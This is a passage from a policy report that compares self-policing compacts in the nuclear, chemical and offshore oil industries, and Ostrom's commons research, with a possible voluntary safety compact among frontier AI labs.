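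INPO also has the expertise to judge what it sees. It matches the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually cannot, and had a budget of $99 million in 2010. Utilities fund it according to how many reactors they own. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has asked whether this compromises INPO's impartiality and has complained that some inspections were not sceptical enough. INPO keeps its grades secret, which probably makes utilities more candid but also makes the question hard for outsiders to settle, because they can't study the grades as King and Lenox studied emissions.

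### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's power was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the case in a letter to a member of the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the chief executive |
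| December 1985 | INPO inspects again, earlier than normal, and gives the plant a 5 |
| January to May 1986 | Pate writes to the chief executive about his managers' defensiveness, sends a team to check on progress and meets him privately |
| October 1986 | INPO inspects again and raises the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| August 1987 | Pate tells a committee of the board that the company's approach has not really changed |
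| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant another 5 |
| January 1988 | Pate asks the company to send his findings to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

These steps were graduated sanctions, ranging from a private warning to exposure before everyone whose support the company needed. The milder ones did little. Peach Bottom stayed open for 27 months after the first warning, even though the oil spill commission later wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown.

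INPO did not uncover the misconduct that closed the plant either. The commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC's order, but Pate's letter gives a different account. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control room more professional. The engineers told managers that operators were misbehaving and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that NRC investigators confirmed that operators had slept on duty, played video games and at times left the control room area unattended.

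INPO had more influence once the plant had closed. The company blamed the operators and submitted a recovery plan in August 1987. Pate told the board committee that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that the improvements would not last because the real fault lay with senior management. In December, after some resistance, the company let an INPO manager read the records of its internal investigation. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. In a letter of 11 January, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

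Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and, according to the local watchdog group TMIA (2019), resigned on 3 February. By March 1989 the company had replaced managers at every level from shift manager to chief executive, and about half of the new managers came from outside, according to a memorandum filed with Stello's paper. The NRC allowed the plant to restart that year.

The sanction worked, but INPO did not impose it alone. While the plant was running, its managers could ignore a bad grade from INPO. After the shutdown, they needed the NRC's permission to restart, and INPO's opinion of them mattered a great deal. The case is good evidence that peer pressure works when a regulator backs it, but much weaker evidence that it works by itself.

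### Why the nuclear record does not prove cause

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. On average, reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and 91 per cent in 2010, according to federal energy statistics. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that there were far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to about a sixth of their 1980s level.

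INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, but nobody knows how much. The NRC also tightened its own rules, utilities trained operators on better simulators, and staff gained experience with reactors that changed little. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that researchers struggle to isolate a programme's effect when nearly every firm in an industry joins at once. They could compare Responsible Care members with non-members, but every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group.

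A serious failure can also go unnoticed when averages are good. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, and both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission on the spill recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute like the nuclear industry's INPO. It also insisted that the institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main lobby group. API wrote technical standards that the government often adopted as regulations, and industry officials told the commission that these had increasingly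 become ones almost any company could meet.

In 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization. The Center shares lessons between companies and collects incident data. It also accredits the auditors who check the safety management systems that federal rules require, as API's *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS* explains. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is also meant to set qualifications for the labs' auditors.

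The Center lacks most of what made INPO effective. It has no inspectors of its own who grade each company in front of its peers, and no insurer bases premiums on its findings. Membership is optional. In May 2016 its members were 14 operators, six drilling contractors and ten suppliers, according to *Beyond Compliance*, a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report suggested that the fees and compulsory audits might be deterring other companies. The National Academies also thought the Center's tie to API cast doubt on its objectivity. The Center's director told Oil & Gas Journal (2016), in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, that companies could use its tools without joining. That spreads good practice but gives companies less reason to join and accept the audits.

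The Center later changed its membership fees, and World Oil (2022) reported that it covered about 75 per cent of hours worked in the offshore industry. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits it with strengthening companies' safety systems but finds its voluntary performance data too incomplete to show how safe the industry is. In 2023 the National Academies listed the Center, a new federal safety agency and stricter rules on wells among several strong improvements since the spill, so the Center's own contribution is hard to measure.

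There were practical reasons not to copy INPO in full. The oil spill commission recognised that oil companies vary more than utilities, use technology that changes faster, and worry about antitrust suits and revealing secrets to competitors. But none of these reasons required the Center to belong to a lobby group.

### The three compacts by kind of rule

The table sorts each compact's main features by Ostrom's seven kinds of rule. The Responsible Care column describes the American programme before its 2002 reform.

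| Kind of rule | Responsible Care | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Members and a trade association; no outside inspector | Inspectors, with an insurer and a regulator behind them | Members and accredited outside auditors |
| Boundary | A condition of joining the trade association; no expulsions | Every nuclear utility belongs; leaving puts insurance at risk | Optional |
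| Choice | More than 100 management practices | Admit inspectors and plan a remedy for each problem | Run a safety management system and have it audited |
| Scope | "Ongoing reduction" of waste, with no amount | Results count toward the grade, including workers' exposure to radiation | No limit on accidents or spills |
| Aggregation | A board of chemical executives decides | A board made up mainly of chief executives decides; INPO's staff grade the plants | Industry members govern it within API |
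| Information | Companies assess themselves | All the chief executives hear every grade; the insurer may see them; the public may not | Members supply audit and incident data; the Center publishes combined figures |
| Payoff | Embarrassment at meetings | Embarrassment, premiums and a possible shutdown by the regulator | A certificate |

### How far AI labs resemble nuclear utilities

In several respects, a frontier lab is more like an oil company than a nuclear utility. When the utilities founded INPO, most had a regional monopoly and charged prices that state regulators approved. A utility could therefore lend its best engineers to a struggling neighbour without losing customers, whereas a lab that did the same for a rival might lose its lead.

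Self-policing can survive competition, though. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. INPO continued to operate, and the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety at those reactors improved after the sales. A reactor earns money only while it runs, and safety problems tend to shut it down, so its owner has a commercial reason to prevent them. A frontier lab, however, can often earn more by launching a model before it has finished testing.

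Nuclear technology also changed slowly. INPO's inspectors kept seeing the same few reactor designs, and a lesson from one plant was still useful at the next one years later. A lab inspected every two years would release several generations of models between inspections. Inspectors from rival labs would also see valuable secrets, so a compact would do better to use former lab staff or evaluators such as METR.

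The most important difference is that INPO could rely on a regulator that could close a plant, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". No American agency licenses frontier models, although the European Commission can restrict them in the EU market. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of self-policing without such backing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies stored coal ash under their own voluntary plan instead of federal rules until 2008, when a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

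However, there are few labs, and they share a reputation. In the earlier example, six firms shared the industry's loss from an accident equally, and the precaution saved the firm that took it 1 a year. If 26 utilities had shared the same loss, it would have saved that firm only 0.23 a year. Each of six labs therefore has more to gain from taking precautions than each utility had, and the labs should find it easier to reach an agreement. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's standing. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can help manage the risks of frontier AI.

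The argument is sound but incomplete, because the loss may not fall equally. A lab could gain business from a rival's disgrace, whereas a utility could not take over the customers of a neighbour that had an accident. Developers outside the compact, including most Chinese ones, can also damage the reputation that its members share. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, which gave them a reason to found a compact but not to make it strict. For more than a decade, they assessed their own compliance.

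Labs could copy INPO's insurance link without waiting for a regulator like the NRC. Trout favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers, to cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Each lab would then pay for the others' carelessness, so it would want to know how they were behaving. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that the labs would set up such an insurer unless the law required them to have the cover. INPO's annual meeting would be easier to copy. Evaluators could grade every lab on how well it had kept its promises, and the chief executives could hear all the grades together. The managers of Peach Bottom received several bad grades before they lost their jobs, so embarrassment alone may not change much at a lab that is ahead of its competitors.

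## Which features predict lasting self-governance

The chemical and nuclear compacts differed in too many ways to show which feature mattered. Ostrom looked for an answer in a wider range of cases, mostly fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Other researchers have since checked her eight design principles against many more communities, and experimenters have tested some of the mechanisms in games played for money.

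### How Ostrom compared her cases

Ostrom and her colleagues screened a bibliography that eventually listed nearly 5,000 case studies and kept those that rested on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she chose cases that showed clearly how people organise themselves, so the cases are not a random sample. Each resource lay within one country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily on it.

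She then recorded which principles each case met. The table counts only those it met in full.

| Her verdict | Cases | Principles met |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Törbel; Japanese mountain villages; Valencia, Murcia and Orihuela; Alicante; Bacarra-Vintar in the Philippines; three California groundwater basins after reform | All that applied |
| Fragile | Gal Oya in Sri Lanka; Port Lameron in Canada | 5 each |
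| Fragile | Alanya in Turkey | 3 |
| Failed | Mojave groundwater basins in California | 3 |
| Failed | The same three California basins before reform; Mawelle in Sri Lanka | 2 each |
| Failed | Kirindi Oya in Sri Lanka | 1 |
| Failed | Bay of Izmir and Bodrum in Turkey | 0 |

Most of the robust cases cannot test Ostrom's principles, because she devised the principles to summarise what those cases had in common. The fragile and failed cases are a fairer test, and they mostly support the principles. But the Alanya fishery survived even though it fully met no more of the principles than the Mojave basins, which failed.

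The three reformed California basins are the most informative cases because they can be compared before and after a change. Water producers around Los Angeles had pumped out too much groundwater, and seawater was entering the basins nearest the coast. The producers negotiated limits and created bodies to manage the water, and the condition of the basins improved. Geography stayed the same, so it cannot explain the improvement, but trust might. People who already trust one another find it easier to hold meetings and to restrain themselves, so some of the principles may result from cooperation rather than cause it. Ostrom called her cases "a limited set" and wanted further work before anyone relied on the pattern.

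### Seventy-seven communities

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They first scored each study from 1 (very unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (very supportive). The average was 3.73, but nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from people arguing about the principles in the abstract.

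They also coded 77 individual cases, recording whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present, and leaving a blank where the original study was unclear. They split three of the principles in two, making 11. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Principle | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
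| Clear membership | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
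| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Dispute settlement | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Recognition by government | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Every principle is associated with success, and all but nesting are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The two rows on monitors are the most useful for designing a compact. Ten communities with monitors failed, but only one failed where the monitors were users or answered to users. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with paid guards. In one, the households hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid them, villagers had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to take too much timber.

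The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker than their fame suggests, since seven of the 20 communities that had them failed. This may be partly because communities don't always enforce the rules they have on paper. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had rising penalties for misusing the forest, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, the development scholar Frances Cleaver found villagers who preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus over water rather than impose penalties.

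These are correlations, and a feature can be a result of how well a group is doing rather than a cause. One study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The researchers concluded that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble. AI companies might likewise invite auditors in after embarrassing incidents, and audited labs would then have had more incidents than unaudited ones.

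### Which combinations go with success

Communities rarely adopt one principle at a time, so the effect of each is hard to separate from the rest. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases to see which principles occur together. Because the study reuses those cases, it does not count as independent confirmation. Teams of three coded each case using a higher standard for success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no problems of conflict or trust. By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 did not.

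Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. The rate of success rose steeply with the number:

| Principles present | Irrigation | Fisheries | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | 30% succeeded | 0% | 20% |
| More than 9 | 86% succeeded | 100% | 83% |

Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that successful cases share and unsuccessful ones lack. No single principle was enough for success. The successful cases differed from the unsuccessful ones mainly in having rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions, and adding graduated sanctions made success more likely still. The unsuccessful cases tended to lack all three, along with monitors who answered to the users. Graduated sanctions therefore seem more effective as part of a set of rules that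 people consider fair than they do alone.

Some principles mattered more for some resources than for others. Clear membership mattered most where the resource moves, as fish do, and accountable monitors mattered more for forests and canals. But 13 of the 20 fishery studies did not make clear whom the monitors answered to.

The sample is also small for this method. Eleven conditions that can each be present or absent give 2,048 possible combinations, and only 27 cases had complete information. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis counting all principles with missing data as absent, then as present, and warned against trusting any particular combination. The general finding that principles work in combination is more reliable. Their definition of success also makes dispute settlement harder to assess as a predictor, because a community that settles its disputes well will almost automatically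 have less conflict.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

An experiment can test cause directly because the researcher decides which group gets which rule. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested Thomas Hobbes's claim that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Some groups could talk, some could fine one another, and some could do both.

In the basic game, eight students each received 25 tokens a round to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource. The shared resource's return per token started high but fell as the group invested more. Each student could gain by investing a little extra there, but the profit disappeared if everyone did. Ostrom (2005) gives the results as a share of the most the group could have earned.

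| What the group could do | Share of the maximum | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Slightly below zero | No fines |
| Talk before every round | 62% (73% elsewhere in the book) | No fines |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% | The gain disappears |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
| Talk, and choose a system of fines (four groups) | 93% | Slightly less, as players seldom fined anyone |
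| Talk, but adopt no system of fines (two groups) | 56% | No fines |

The players' talk had no legal force, and standard game theory predicts it would change nothing. It worked partly because people disliked breaking a promise. Players who could only talk saw only the group's total after each round, so they could not tell who had cheated. They scolded the unknown cheat anyway, and the cheat tended to return to the agreement.

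Fines were worth their cost only when players could also talk to each other. A player paid between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone else between 10 and 80 cents. Most fines hit people who had taken too much, but a few players who had been fined retaliated against those who had taken least, suspecting them of having imposed the fine. In the four groups that chose their own fines, players broke the agreement only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the two groups that adopted none. Because the groups chose whether to adopt fines, the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. Still, the result agrees with the voting experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, in which a computer sometimes overrode the vote at random.

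Later experiments give more support to communication than to fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment in which players moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens. Fines increased the harvest only when the players could also talk. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that fines between players raised neither cooperation nor yields, whether or not the players could talk.

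Fines can also backfire. The economists Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game in rural Colombia with villagers who gathered wood in real forests. In some groups, the experimenters limited the time each person could spend in the forest and set a fine for exceeding the limit, but a player had only a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in any round. The villagers kept closer to the limit at first, then drifted back toward taking too much. Their choices became more selfish, and they ended up with less than groups that could talk to each other but faced no fine. Outsiders had imposed the rule and rarely enforced it, and a badly designed compact would put a lab's staff in roughly the same position.

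People also break agreements more often when the temptation is greater. When players could talk and had ten tokens each, groups earned close to 100 per cent of the maximum and players broke their word in 5 per cent of decisions. With 25 tokens each, they broke it in 13 per cent. The stakes were small in both versions, and players could not leave to start a rival game.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

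Evidence from real companies is messier but more relevant to the labs. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a policy of waiving or reducing penalties for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them promptly and fixed them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out under what conditions facilities that had committed to this kind of self-policing went on to comply better.

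Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

The two findings about regulators can both be true, though they look contradictory. A company that promises under threat may do only enough to end the threat. Managers at a company that volunteers probably believe in the promise. Regular inspection may help them win arguments inside the company, and it assures them that competitors are not getting away with doing less. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

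The study cannot prove that inspection caused the improvement, because the companies chose whether to take part and regulators do not pick their targets at random. It also covers promises to obey existing laws, while the labs' promises mostly go beyond any law, except where a statute such as California's requires a company to follow its own framework. This difference makes the finding more worrying for the labs, because these factories needed close watching before they reliably kept a promise to do what the law already required.

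### From fisheries to AI labs

Ostrom's criteria would have excluded the labs from her book. She left out situations in which the users of a resource could do major harm to outsiders, which ruled out every case of one-sided pollution. She also left out groups that could form a cartel and influence the market price. Her evidence therefore doesn't show whether the principles hold when outsiders bear the harm.

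A fisherman who overfishes eventually has fewer fish to catch, as do his neighbours, but if somebody uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer first. The labs do share a joint reputation, so evidence from shared resources such as fisheries and pastures transfers best to harms that damage that reputation. A compact could then last for decades by serving its members while doing little for anybody else. Responsible Care has lasted about forty years, but that doesn't show that it reduced pollution.

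Villagers can dismiss a lazy guard and have a reason to, because they lose the timber. An auditor who answered only to the six signatories of the Joint Commitment would satisfy the wording of the principle about monitors, but most of the people with a reason to dismiss a lenient auditor would have no say. The nearest AI equivalent of the village guard is an auditor who also answers to somebody outside the industry.

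Mistakes are also harder to undo for frontier labs than for the groups Ostrom studied. She expected users to learn by trial and error, and she accepted that some dams would wash out after the first heavy rains. But she studied only renewable resources, and an overgrazed meadow can recover if people change the rules in time. If labs discovered a gap in their tests only because someone had started an epidemic with a model's help, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

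In many commons, users can easily watch one another. In one Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land at a time before moving to the next, so others can see anyone who takes water out of turn. Labs train models in private, and their competitors may not learn of a new one until months later. Labs may also care less about the distant future. Ostrom contrasted village fishermen, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters, with the crews of large trawlers, who can move on when the fish run out. A lab that expects the race to be over in two years may, like those crews, give little weight to what happens afterwards.

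Outside money may weaken cooperation too. Several studies in the review found that communities with closer ties to markets cooperated less or managed their resources worse, perhaps because their members depended less on the resource. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that the key feature Ostrom's successful cases shared was a community of "mutually vulnerable actors". The labs are vulnerable to one another's accidents, but each also has investors who will reward it for getting ahead.

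### The case for applying the principles anyway

People who think Ostrom's work applies to frontier labs can point first to the size of the group. Six labs is a smaller group than the eight students in the experiments and far smaller than any village she studied. The labs' chief executives can meet in one room, and they will keep dealing with one another.

Ostrom also wrote that people are unlikely to cooperate when they care little about the future, distrust one another, and cannot communicate, make binding agreements or arrange for monitoring and enforcement. The labs are impatient and distrust one another, but they could remove the other obstacles, since they can sign contracts and admit evaluators, and antitrust law leaves them some room to talk about safety. The experiments support this argument, because strangers made and kept agreements within a single session.

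Communication helps less when some competitors don't take part. Ostrom reports a shared-resource game run by Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker in which only six of the eight players could talk to each other. When the other two could take as much as they liked, the group earned 6 per cent of the maximum. The six reached an agreement in fewer than a third of the rounds and often broke it, since anyone who cheated could blame the outsiders. When there were known limits on what the outsiders could take, the groups earned between 69 and 80 per cent. The experimenters ran each version only three to five times, but the situation closely resembles a safety compact that leaves out the Chinese developers. The results also suggest that members need to know the limits on what outsiders will do, even if the outsiders never join.

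Defenders of self-governance answer the problem of harm to outsiders by letting companies govern their own daily conduct while courts and governments above them protect everyone else. The California water producers similarly used courts and state law to enforce their own settlements. Ostrom insisted on distinguishing a regulator that writes the rules from a court that enforces rules people have written for themselves. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she calls a system with many such centres of decision polycentric.

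Cox and colleagues thought it plausible that nesting and several other principles would work on a larger scale, but they had not tested this, and nesting has the weakest support of any principle in their data. A higher layer of governance can also do damage. After Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957, villagers who had looked after them began to cut freely, and in 1978 the government started to hand forests back. This danger is smaller for the labs because they have fewer working rules for a government to destroy.

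In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four colleagues listed reasons why lessons from villages might not carry over to global problems. These included the accelerating pace of change and having only one globe to experiment on, both of which apply to AI. Layers of governance can protect outsiders, but only if one of the layers is a government willing to act. The cases of Short and Toffel's factories and the Peach Bottom nuclear plant also suggest this.

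The table ranks nine features, giving equal weight to strength of evidence and closeness to the labs' situation. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring features could easily swap places.

| Rank | Feature | Strength of evidence | Closeness to the labs' situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government inspection behind the promise | Moderate: a decade of data on American factories, though not an experiment | High: competing companies whose harm falls on others |
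| 2 | Monitors who answer to the people at risk | Strong in the commons: 27 of 28 communities succeeded | Medium: labs can admit evaluators, but most of the people at risk are outsiders |
| 3 | Members talk and choose their own rules | Strong in experiments, moderate in the field | Medium: the labs are few and can meet, within antitrust law |
| 4 | Clear membership | Strong in the field | Medium: members are easy to list, but important rivals stay out |
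| 5 | Dispute settlement | Moderate: only eight communities lacked it | Medium: clothing companies accepted it in the Bangladesh Accord |
| 6 | Fair shares and rules that fit local conditions | Strong, but from few cases | Low: the technology changes faster than a pasture does |
| 7 | Graduated sanctions | Moderate in the field, mixed for fines in experiments | Medium for late reports, low for catastrophic breaches |
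| 8 | Recognition by government | Moderate to weak | Low: villages needed officials to leave them alone, while labs need officials to back their rules |
| 9 | Nested layers | Weakest of the eight principles | Low: the layers were mostly villages and canals, not companies and states |
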